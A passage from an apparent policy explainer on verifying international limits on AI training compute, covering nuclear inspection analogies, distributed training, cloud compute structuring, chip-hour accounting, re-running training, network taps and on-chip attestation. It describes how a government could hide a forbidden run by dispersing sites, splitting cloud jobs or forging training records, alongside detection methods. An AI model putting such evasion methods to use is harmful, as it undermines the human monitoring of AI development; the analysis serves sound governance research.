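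The first reason applies less well to AI. A government might train a secret model to speed up its research or break into foreign computers, and it could do both without revealing the model. If an agreement prohibited the training, announcing it would also risk penalties. A change of leadership could still expose the project, though perhaps years after the model was finished.

The five cases may also be unusual because they were large projects, and most belonged to governments that foreign intelligence services had strong reasons to watch. Smaller efforts attracted less attention. According to Baker, the IAEA failed to notice weapons research in Yugoslavia and South Korean purchases for a weapons program while both countries were under its inspections. A modest AI cluster in a country nobody suspects might be more like these efforts than like Natanz.

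A list of real programmes also leaves out false alarms. American intelligence agencies missed much of Iraq's secret weapons work before 1991, then wrongly judged before the 2003 invasion that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. The earlier failure may have made the later claim easier to believe.

The wider record is somewhat more reassuring. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. None acquired a weapon while a member, although North Korea did after withdrawing. But the IAEA deserves only part of the credit. It has investigated real undeclared facilities in four countries, but its ordinary procedures didn't uncover the first such site in any of them. It was acting mainly on intelligence tips in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had special powers in Iraq after the war.

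### Uranium leaves particles, but computing doesn't

Inspectors at a suspected nuclear site can wipe surfaces to look for traces of nuclear material. Enriching uranium with centrifuges scatters distinctive particles, and the samples may contain some. The IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

Training a model leaves no comparable physical residue in the building. Once an operator switches the chips off, the heat and the rhythmic power demand stop. If the operator then removes the chips, an inspector may find only an empty hall with a large electricity supply and cooling system, which a cryptocurrency mine would also have. Old meter readings and satellite images might show that the site was once active, but not what its computers were doing.

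Testing a nuclear weapon also tends to reveal it. A network of sensor stations monitors for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests. By contrast, training an AI model produces no explosion, and a government can test the finished model inside the same building.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear inspection with the evaluation of AI systems. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, such as the neutron readings that distinguished types of missile under a 1987 treaty. Researchers have no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This is a serious problem for judging a model but less of a problem for finding a cluster, because chip counts and power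 use are also physical measurements.

The concentrated chip supply chain does give AI investigators an advantage. Baker describes uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralized, so an investigator may know more about how many chips a country could own than about how much uranium it could enrich.

Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable target. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics think those figures are two to eight times too high, but physics doesn't lower them each year. The number of chips needed to reach a given AI capability, however, falls as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that an agreement could prevent violations of a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments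 time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

### Which nuclear lessons have changed?

In a 2023 study, Baker was cautiously optimistic that verifying rules on large training runs could become about as difficult as the nuclear verification problems governments have already managed. Researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

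The second recommendation comes directly from the experience in Iraq. The negotiators who designed the IAEA's standard inspections had assumed that intelligence agencies would report secret sites, that most countries would find a complete nuclear program too difficult, and that nobody would accept inspectors with wider access. After 1991, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit suspected undeclared sites. It has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested, since Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program under one. The IAEA's evaluations can also be slow. For 2021, it was still checking 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

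The 2023 study concentrated on verification features built into chips. Later work still recommends preparing early but relies less on those features. In 2025, Baker and colleagues warned that existing versions can probably be hacked and that some chips might need replacing. They added devices that inspectors could attach to existing equipment, and treated whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. This change fits the historical cases, in which people and intelligence agencies exposed most of the secret programmes.

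The search for hidden sites has also become more prominent. The 2023 study discussed chips at undeclared locations mainly in an appendix, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes locating AI compute one of its three main goals. Baker and colleagues explain that a gap in this search would be serious because a government that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Iraq, Iran and Syria all built secret facilities while inspectors were checking the declared ones.

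## Does spreading training over many small sites defeat detection?

Each of those nuclear programs depended on a few large buildings that someone could eventually find. A government training an AI model in secret might avoid this problem if it could divide the work among many small sites, none unusual enough to attract attention.

### Why training has stayed in one place

During training, chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Adding chips to a run increases how much data has to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology then available, nobody could efficiently complete a run larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, because moving the data would take too much of that time.

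Ordinary internet connections would severely slow decentralized training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model with 671 billion parameters over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Exchanging one full set of updates would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for the run would take about 5,000 years.

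Researchers have reduced this traffic mainly by having the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. A 2023 method called DiLoCo cut the traffic up to 500-fold this way, with a small loss in performance. Sites can also compress their messages by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes, then add what they left out to a later message. Another approach divides the model so that each site holds only part of it.

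These methods make training less efficient. Epoch AI notes that with DiLoCo, going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run spread over thousands of groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one. Dispersal could still put individual sites below a reporting threshold.

### What has distributed training achieved?

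Companies already train some frontier models in more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the developers have not said how far apart the sites were. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google, presents a newer version of DiLoCo that copes better with failures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained with this version across four American regions matched the quality of single-site training on standard tests.

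Spreading training over many sites doesn't necessarily hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites, each of which would still be enormous. It also predicts that developers will expand single sites to several gigawatts before they resort to splitting training between sites.

Runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. The table lists the main ones whose developers have published enough to estimate the compute. For Consilience and Covenant-72B, the estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

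| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable machines |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Anyone, for most of the run |

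Covenant-72B appears to be the largest of these by compute as of early December 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Meta's model, which was trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens, did better on some other tests. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison isn't well controlled. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thinks users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. The most recent run in the table, which *Agora* (2026) describes, finished in June 2026 and used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

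Two other developers claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces training at the 100-billion-parameter scale. But a large model trained on few tokens may need less compute than a smaller one trained on many, so parameter counts alone don't show which run used the most compute.

Covenant-72B would have stayed within even the strictest limit discussed earlier, 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than Covenant-72B. The gap may narrow, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. But Epoch AI didn't expect internet training to catch up this decade, mostly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

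That forecast is about open projects that need volunteers or paying supporters. A government with its own chips wouldn't have to recruit anyone, but it would have to hide its sites, which these projects never tried to do. Covenant-72B, for example, coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. These runs are good evidence that training over the internet works at a modest scale, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether anyone could keep it secret.

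### Traces that fade

Dispersal hurts satellite searches the most. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to register any cluster with more than 16 H100e. At 1.5 kW per chip, a site at that limit would draw 24 kW, as much as about 20 American homes. The image classifier described earlier missed every data center below 10 MW, which is about 400 times that much power. A site this small could fit in an ordinary office and would need no cooling towers or substation for an analyst to spot.

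Grid data would be little better. Total electricity use would be at least as high as before, but it would be divided among many meters, so no single customer would stand out. The regular swings in power demand that training causes would also be hard to see, because the chips at a site with 16 H100s could change its demand by only about 11 kW.

Small sites also don't need custom-built transformers, industrial chillers or thousands of fast network switches, so investigators would lose the combination of orders that might expose a large cluster.

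How well spreading out training hides it depends on the size of each site. If a government divided a 750 MW facility among ten sites, each would still need 75 MW, and power companies and analysts using satellite images would have a reasonable chance of noticing them. The searches fail only when the sites are very small, which is also when training is likely to lose the most efficiency.

### Traces that survive

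Spreading training over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Kryś and colleagues make this point in defense of export controls, and it applies equally to chip registries. Dispersed training is less efficient, so a hidden run would need more chips, and more would be missing from the records. If it needed 50 percent more, for example, a 10^26 FLOP run lasting two months would require 75,000 H100e instead of 50,000.

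But the count would have to be very accurate. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies partly on governments finding and tracking "a very large percentage" of existing chips when an agreement begins. Missing only 1 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would leave 220,000 H100e untracked, nearly three times what this run would need. Most of those chips would probably belong to many unrelated owners, but without a large building to look for, investigators would find it harder to tell innocent owners from participants in a secret run.

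Using many sites would probably also involve more people, since someone has to install the machines at each one and return when they fail. MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all those technicians would stay silent. This seems right, but a technician who services a few servers in an office might know nothing about the other sites or what the machines are for, and only the organizers could reveal the whole project. A good whistleblower program would therefore need to collect and compare minor reports, since one odd server room might not be worth investigating by itself.

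A dispersed project would also leave more financial records, because it would have to rent more premises and pay more electricity and internet bills than a project at a single site. MIRI argues that a rule forcing an evader to use more sites would also greatly increase the financial manipulation the evader needed. But each bill would look ordinary, so a bank would have to connect the payments to notice anything. Banks already look for customers who split large deposits to avoid reporting rules, but nobody seems to have tested whether similar methods would find scattered AI chips.

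Spreading training over many sites could help inspections more than any other detection method, because finding one site might lead to the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 sites has an independent 1 percent chance of being discovered in a year. Investigators would then have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If that site's records or network traffic identify the others, investigators could uncover the whole project. Otherwise, they have found one small cluster whose owner can deny any connection to a larger run. MIRI acknowledges that an operator could make the links hard to trace, and says only that a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, "may" find them.

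The sites also have to communicate over outside networks, where an internet provider or an intelligence agency might notice traffic that would have stayed on internal cables in a single data center. Methods that reduce this traffic make it less conspicuous, but they tend to make training less effective.

Finding a site might not stop the training. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which the remaining machines reorganize themselves when one fails, with no central operator to shut down. As of mid-2025, no training project had become fully decentralized. An open project of this kind might break a compute limit without hiding, and governments would then have trouble enforcing the limit rather than detecting the violation.

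### Why did MIRI add a memory limit?

MIRI's original treaty already prohibited unregistered chips from working together above the 16 H100e limit, wherever they were. It also treated chips at different sites as one cluster if a fast enough connection joined them. The drafters chose a speed that almost no home or ordinary business connection reaches, because they thought anything slower would be impractical for training large models.

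Distributed training weakened that assumption. In April 2026, MIRI concluded that the rule prohibited such training but might not be enforceable, because the owner of each small site could claim to be doing nothing wrong. To assess how serious this problem was, a MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator that extended their results to larger runs.

MIRI then added a second limit, under which a cluster would also have to be registered if its chips together had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit matters for chips with a lot of memory for their speed. If a chip had as much memory as an H100 but half the speed, the old rule would allow 32 of them at an unregistered site, while the new one would allow 16.

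Limiting memory makes sense because most training over the internet requires every participant to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos describes this as a structural limit, since the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Methods that divide the model among sites can avoid this limit, but they have their own communication overhead.

According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites. If the number of insiders also rose fivefold, from the 2,000 in the earlier example to 10,000, the chance of keeping the secret for three years would fall from 55 percent to 5 percent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because one technician can look after several sites.

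MIRI published these early estimates before its full research report, and they rest on a simulator that extrapolates to scales nobody has tried. It is fairly clear that the memory limit would make evasion harder, but exactly how much harder is much less certain.

### Can cloud companies detect a divided run?

A developer could rent chips instead of owning them, and divide a training run among several cloud accounts so that each job stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect it without reading customers' code or data.

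The method first sorts individual jobs. For each job, the cloud company measures the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. The job is labeled training if all three exceed set thresholds, and potential training if only one or two do. The threshold for total operations is deliberately low. To enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, for example, the paper suggests looking at jobs as small as 10^24.

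It then looks for jobs that may be part of the same training run. It adds up a customer's consecutive jobs, since one might continue training the model that another started. It also adds up simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and checks combinations of the two. Four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10^25 operations would total 1.2 × 10^26 and lead to an inspection, even though each is below the limit.

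Seferis and Fist test this method by argument rather than experiment. They consider different ways of dividing or disguising a run and explain why the method should catch them. For example, they note that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computing the training needs. They did not run the method on real cloud records, so its detection probability and false-alarm rate have not been measured. The workload data that cloud companies have published also isn't representative of frontier training.

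False alarms could be a bigger problem than the paper assumes. About 5,600 H100e running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would complete 10^26 operations in 18 months, the longest training time the paper considers. A customer using that many chips only to run a finished model for its users could therefore be flagged. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear such customers.

The method can also miss a divided run if the separate jobs exchange almost no data. Seferis and Fist acknowledged this but doubted that such training would work at the frontier, and argued that even a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect. They relied partly on the fact that distributed training experiments had used models of no more than a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, at 72 times that size, weakens this part of their argument, although its participants still exchanged data regularly.

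Cloud companies would also have to verify their customers' identities and share records with one another or a regulator. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought detection would be difficult without such sharing and that work on identity checks was moving too slowly. The November 2026 US rule that requires data centers to investigate some customers may help a little. These measures would not reveal a government training on its own chips.

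### Two assessments

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a dispersed operation secret, but it assumes a treaty under which governments have located nearly all AI chips, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections at short notice. No such treaty exists. MIRI campaigns for one, so it has an interest in showing that the treaty would be enforceable, although it did publish a weakness in its own draft.

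Other researchers emphasize that dispersal makes searching for buildings less effective. Scher and Thiergart gave dispersal as a main reason to track chips rather than buildings. Epoch AI warns that training over the internet limits which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on large data centers. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images only to supplement other methods.

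These views are compatible because none of the safeguards MIRI relies on requires recognizing a data center from above. If satellites and grid data were the only detection methods, a well-dispersed project would have a good chance of staying hidden.

How well chip tracking could replace them depends on the size of the forbidden run. A run of 10^27 FLOP in two months would take at least 500,000 H100e, more than 2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and a careful count might show that many missing. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 500, plus extra to make up for the compute wasted by dispersal. A worldwide count is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal so few missing chips, so enforcing a limit that low would depend mostly on informants and on inspectors who could connect one small site to another.

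## How can inspectors verify what a facility contains and does?

Satellite images, chip records and informants can lead investigators to a suspected building, but inspectors may still have to go inside to find out whether it holds a cluster. At a declared data center, they may already know how many chips there are and need to find out what those chips are doing, which is harder.

### Inspecting a suspected site

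No AI agreement provides for challenge inspections yet, so the likely steps have to be inferred from proposals and nuclear practice. Suppose a company has declared a data center with 2,000 H100s, and another government suspects that it holds more. That government would request an inspection, naming the building and giving a reason, and the agreement would set a deadline for the host to let the inspectors in.

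Short notice matters because a cluster leaves no physical residue once someone removes it. Unplugging and moving thousands of chips takes time, so a few hours' warning would be much safer than a few weeks'. Inspectors could also watch the exits while they waited to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes permanent joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a declared data center. It cites the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent and estimates that governments could set up the monitoring within two years.

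Inspectors could compare the building with its plans, which the IAEA does at nuclear sites and calls design information verification. According to Baker and colleagues, IAEA inspectors visit a facility, sometimes during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, inspectors could check whether the areas of the rooms add up to the building's full floor area, and trace the power cables and cooling pipes to their ends. If 10,000 H100e fit in about 2,000 square meters, an unexplained space of 200 square meters could hold about 1,000.

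This check works best during construction, before the walls are closed up. Nobody would have inspected a secret building at that stage, but old satellite images might show some of its layout.

The inspectors would then count the chips. They don't need to examine all of them, because a random sample will probably reveal a large discrepancy. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the operator's list are missing or fake, and inspectors check *n* entries at random, then:

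chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing or fake, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1 percent are, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. The required sample is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and read their identities electronically, since the dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have passed a check of the labels.

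A sample drawn from the operator's list can't reveal chips that were never on it, but the power accounting described earlier can help find them. At 1.5 kW per chip, the 2,000 declared H100s should need about 3 MW. If the meter reads 12 MW, the other 9 MW could supply 6,000 more. If each chip needs between 1 and 2 kW, there could be between 4,000 and 10,000 undeclared H100s. The extra power could also be running ordinary servers, so inspectors would need to see what it was supplying.

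Inspectors would also have to make sure that the meter measures all the power the site uses. Baker and colleagues mention checking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the meter reading with the site's electrical equipment, cooling and heat output. If a site draws 3 MW but has chillers for 12 MW, it may simply be planning to expand, so inspectors might ask when the rest of the equipment will arrive.

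Finally, inspectors could leave cameras behind. IAEA cameras show signs of tampering if someone opens them, and inspectors check them at the site. Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors would want to install their own and point them at the chips. The cameras could show that nobody had added, removed or altered hardware between visits, but not what the hardware was computing.

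### What if the host refuses?

Honest hosts may also refuse entry to protect their secrets, and the more often they do, the less a refusal reveals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building hides a cluster, and that a guilty host would refuse 90 percent of the time and an honest one 20 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a hidden cluster to 33 percent. If less intrusive inspections gave honest hosts less reason to refuse, and they did so only 2 percent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 83 percent. Protecting hosts' secrets therefore also helps inspectors detect hidden clusters.

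An agreement could also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that governments may presume that a country refusing nuclear inspections is hiding a substantive violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal the same way. Refusal would then be enough to establish a breach, but inspectors still wouldn't know what the facility contains or does.

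They also suggest responding in stages. The inspecting side could first ask for clarification, then investigate the discrepancy, and then demand more intrusive checks limited to that problem. If these failed, it could impose partial penalties or demand that the operator pause the cluster. A pause seems especially useful when time is short, because it stops any forbidden run while the two sides argue. It would be costly if the cluster was doing legitimate work, and it would do little about a building whose owner denied having a cluster.

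### Accounting for every chip-hour

At a declared site, an operator could use chips that inspectors have already counted for work it hasn't reported. Compute accounting is a way to look for this. The inspectors work out how much computing the site could have done and subtract the work they have verified. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, so a site with 10,000 H100s has this many available over 30 days:

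10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 7.2 million chip-hours

Suppose the operator declares 4 million chip-hours for training, 2.2 million for running a finished model for its users, and 0.6 million for repairs and idle time. These add up to 6.8 million, which leaves 400,000 chip-hours, or about 6 percent, unexplained. At 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, those hours would be enough for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than the strictest limit discussed earlier, 10^24 FLOP, but two such months would exceed it.

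The same percentage gap matters much more at a larger site. A facility with 500,000 H100e would have 20 million unexplained chip-hours a month, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly three times what the entire 10,000-chip site could do in a month.

The declared hours may also be wrong. An operator could do its declared work faster than it admits and use the time it saves for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest calculating how many hours the work should have taken:

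chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of its maximum speed that a chip achieves. At 40 percent utilization, the 4 million training hours would complete about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 50 percent, the same work would take 3.2 million hours. If the operator reached 50 percent while claiming 40, it would have another 800,000 chip-hours to spare, twice the gap the inspectors could see and enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

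Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming high utilization, but then an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would appear to have 800,000 hours missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Governments might dislike teaching a rival to train models faster, although many developers already reach around 50 percent.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run needs 10^25 FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could claim that the chips were repeating calculations when they were doing something else. An agreement could limit how much repetition it accepts, but this would make some honest training less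 efficient.

Inspectors could also compare the facility's pattern of power use with what they expect from the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think this would be more reliable if inspectors had temporary access to the code. They could watch an approved program run, record its power use and network activity, and afterwards check only that the measurements stayed similar. If the operator changed the program substantially, inspectors would have to look at the code again.

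All these methods leave some margin of error, and Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. For a site of this size, an agreement with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could tolerate that fairly well, since all the site's chips together would need about eight years to reach the limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to enforce, because an operator could exceed it with chip-hours that fell within the margin of error.

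### Re-running a sample of the work

Compute accounting depends on accurate declarations, so inspectors need a way to check that the declared work happened. They could check training by repeating parts of it. The operator would keep checkpoints, the code, the training data and a record of the order in which the model received the data. Inspectors would choose a checkpoint at random, rerun the training from there to the next one, and see whether they got the same model. They could check work done for users by giving the model a sample of the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

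Suppose the record of the training run has 1,000 segments. If 5 percent are false, re-running 60 segments chosen at random gives inspectors at least a 95 percent chance of catching a false one. That would take 6 percent of the original 4 million chip-hours, or 240,000, which about 330 chips could do in a month.

The false segments might be less common than that. Baker and colleagues warn that a record pieced together from several runs might fail only at the few points where the pieces join. A random sample would probably miss these points, so inspectors would also need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One such test checks whether each checkpoint has partly memorized the data it has just seen, as a real one normally would. Inspectors could also require the operator to verifiably randomize the model's starting values and the order of its data, which makes a false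 record harder to prepare. A few experiments support some of these defenses, but someone could still find a new way to deceive inspectors.

A re-run may not exactly match even an accurate record, because the result can depend on the type of chip and on random variation in how it operates. In some of the training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and too strict a limit would produce false alarms.

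The operator won't want to hand over its model and code, which may be its most valuable secrets. One proposal is a small "trusted cluster" that both sides help secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips so that they could trust the results. The operator would control the surrounding room, search people as they left and block stray signals, so that little more than a pass or a fail could get out. Harack and colleagues also propose a jointly verified data center. The other main part of their scheme is special-purpose monitoring equipment in the data centers under inspection.

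### Listening to the network

Re-running the declared work can show that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors might be able to rule out other work by using network taps, which record data as it travels between machines, and comparing that traffic with what the declared work should produce.

A tap close to the chips captures the most information. But the fastest links between chips often use proprietary technology, and manufacturers build memory into the same package as the processor, so adding a tap there would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. They also carry on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to record only a sample.

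Nobody has worked out how to analyze these records fully. Baker and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to confirm that the traffic came only from the declared program. Inspectors would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic, or a way to test it without seeing its contents.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an undated working draft, tries to address the secrecy problem. Its taps would give inspectors only hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the data. The process would go roughly as follows:

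1. A tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator brings the matching data into a room with no outside network connection.
4. Computers in the room check that the data produces the same hashes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
5. The inspectors receive only the answer that both sides agreed to disclose in advance.

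The operator can't replace the data later without the inspectors noticing, because they already have its hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, since each could supply its own devices and compare the results.

The draft also considers false alarms. Its scheme would involve checking millions of pieces of work a day, so even if only one in a million failed because of a software bug or a random hardware error, there would be a few false alarms every day. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every failed check as a violation, but dismissing them all as technical faults could let a cheater go undetected. The draft proposes studying the common errors before deployment and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest, but doesn't yet specify the procedure.

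Taps are also useless if data can enter or leave by an unmonitored route. Proposed defenses include guarding the perimeter, controlling who touches the equipment, and installing sensors for unusual radio or sound signals. The sensors would send inspectors only an alarm.

### Can the chips report on themselves?

A chip could also keep its own record of what it does. Many chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to stop them from starting unless their basic software carries an approved signature. That software could log the chip's activity and produce signed certificates, for example confirming that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip could also keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued, so that the operator couldn't delete an inconvenient one without being noticed.

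This would give inspectors the most detailed information of any method. It could also protect secrets through Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI. Someone has also published a limited, open-source version of the certificates. These are useful demonstrations, but everyone in the pilot was cooperating, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would withstand a government trying to cheat.

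Similar security features have a discouraging record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies in this area. Companies can fix some flaws once they are found, but flaws in the hardware itself usually remain for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chip's designer might also be helping its government cheat, in which case inspectors would have to take some chips apart and examine them layer by layer under a microscope.

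| Method | What it could prove | What inspectors must trust | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Roughly how much computing happened | The sensors and their estimate of the chips' efficiency | They read no code or data |
| Re-running | That declared work really happened | The trusted cluster and the tests for false records | Only a brief result leaves the room |
| Network taps | That the traffic fits the declared work | That the taps cover every important link | The operator keeps the data and inspectors get hashes |
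| On-chip reporting | Which code and data the chips used | The chip's design, manufacture and private key | The chip certifies a result without revealing the data |

A simpler option is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run a finished model for users but would struggle to train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set this up in less than a year.

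Progress in distributed training has made this less attractive, because the limit would have to be extremely low to stop methods like DiLoCo. Even the limits Scher and Thiergart had in mind might prevent a model from producing images or video, though it could still produce text.

### How soon could this work?

Baker and colleagues organize verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own if fully developed. The three technical layers would combine several tools. The other three, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, are single tools that could each reveal any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues treat site inspections, cameras, design checks and satellite images as supplements, because a determined cheater might get around them. The table lists their main concern about each layer next to the closest estimate from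 Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | Main concern in Baker and colleagues | Closest estimate from Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Severe security problems; chips may need replacing | Medium feasibility, 1–4 years |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Medium, 2–5 years for a related device |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Unsolved technical problems | Sensors: high, 1–3 years; re-running: medium, 1–5 years |
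| Whistleblower programs | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal | High, under 1 year |
| Interviews | Depends on how well accomplices can lie | High, under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | High, under 1 year |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They made these estimates quickly in 2024 and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to act as the United States did after the September 11 attacks. A five-year estimate would therefore count from when governments made that commitment, not from 2024.

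Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile. Scher and Thiergart think compute accounting could be ready in less than a year, but it would rely on sensors that need one to three years and re-running that might need up to five. They note that access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so a rough version could perhaps start sooner if inspectors had much more access to the operator's code.

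Harack and colleagues reach a similar overall conclusion, that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that training works almost as well across many small sites as in one place, and that militaries will use the computers under inspection. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but their view that inspectors could use the human layers first and the technical ones later fits both sets of estimates.

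This agreement is less reassuring because some of the same people worked on several of the reports. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report with Harack, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The field is small, and according to Baker and colleagues, most of its open technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware, which is very little money for equipment that is supposed to withstand the world's best intelligence agencies.

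### Spying, military sites and cost

The most obvious objection to inspections is that inspectors might be spies, or that their equipment might secretly steal data or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues propose using devices with simple, open designs that both sides have examined, and taking apart a random selection to check that they match those designs. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site under the operator's supervision, much as the IAEA does.

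Limiting how much information inspectors can take out of a facility does much to protect its secrets. If they received one yes-or-no answer a day, they would learn at most 365 bits in a year. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way. A single answer could still reveal a sensitive fact if inspectors were free to choose the question, so both sides would have to agree on the questions, or at least on the kind of test.

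This protection weakens when human inspectors need to see intermediate results to decide what to test next. AI systems might eventually do this work, since an operator could erase their memories afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. Both sides must also decide how much of the inspection method to publish. Publishing it lets experts find flaws, but also lets a cheater practice privately on an exact copy of the system. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

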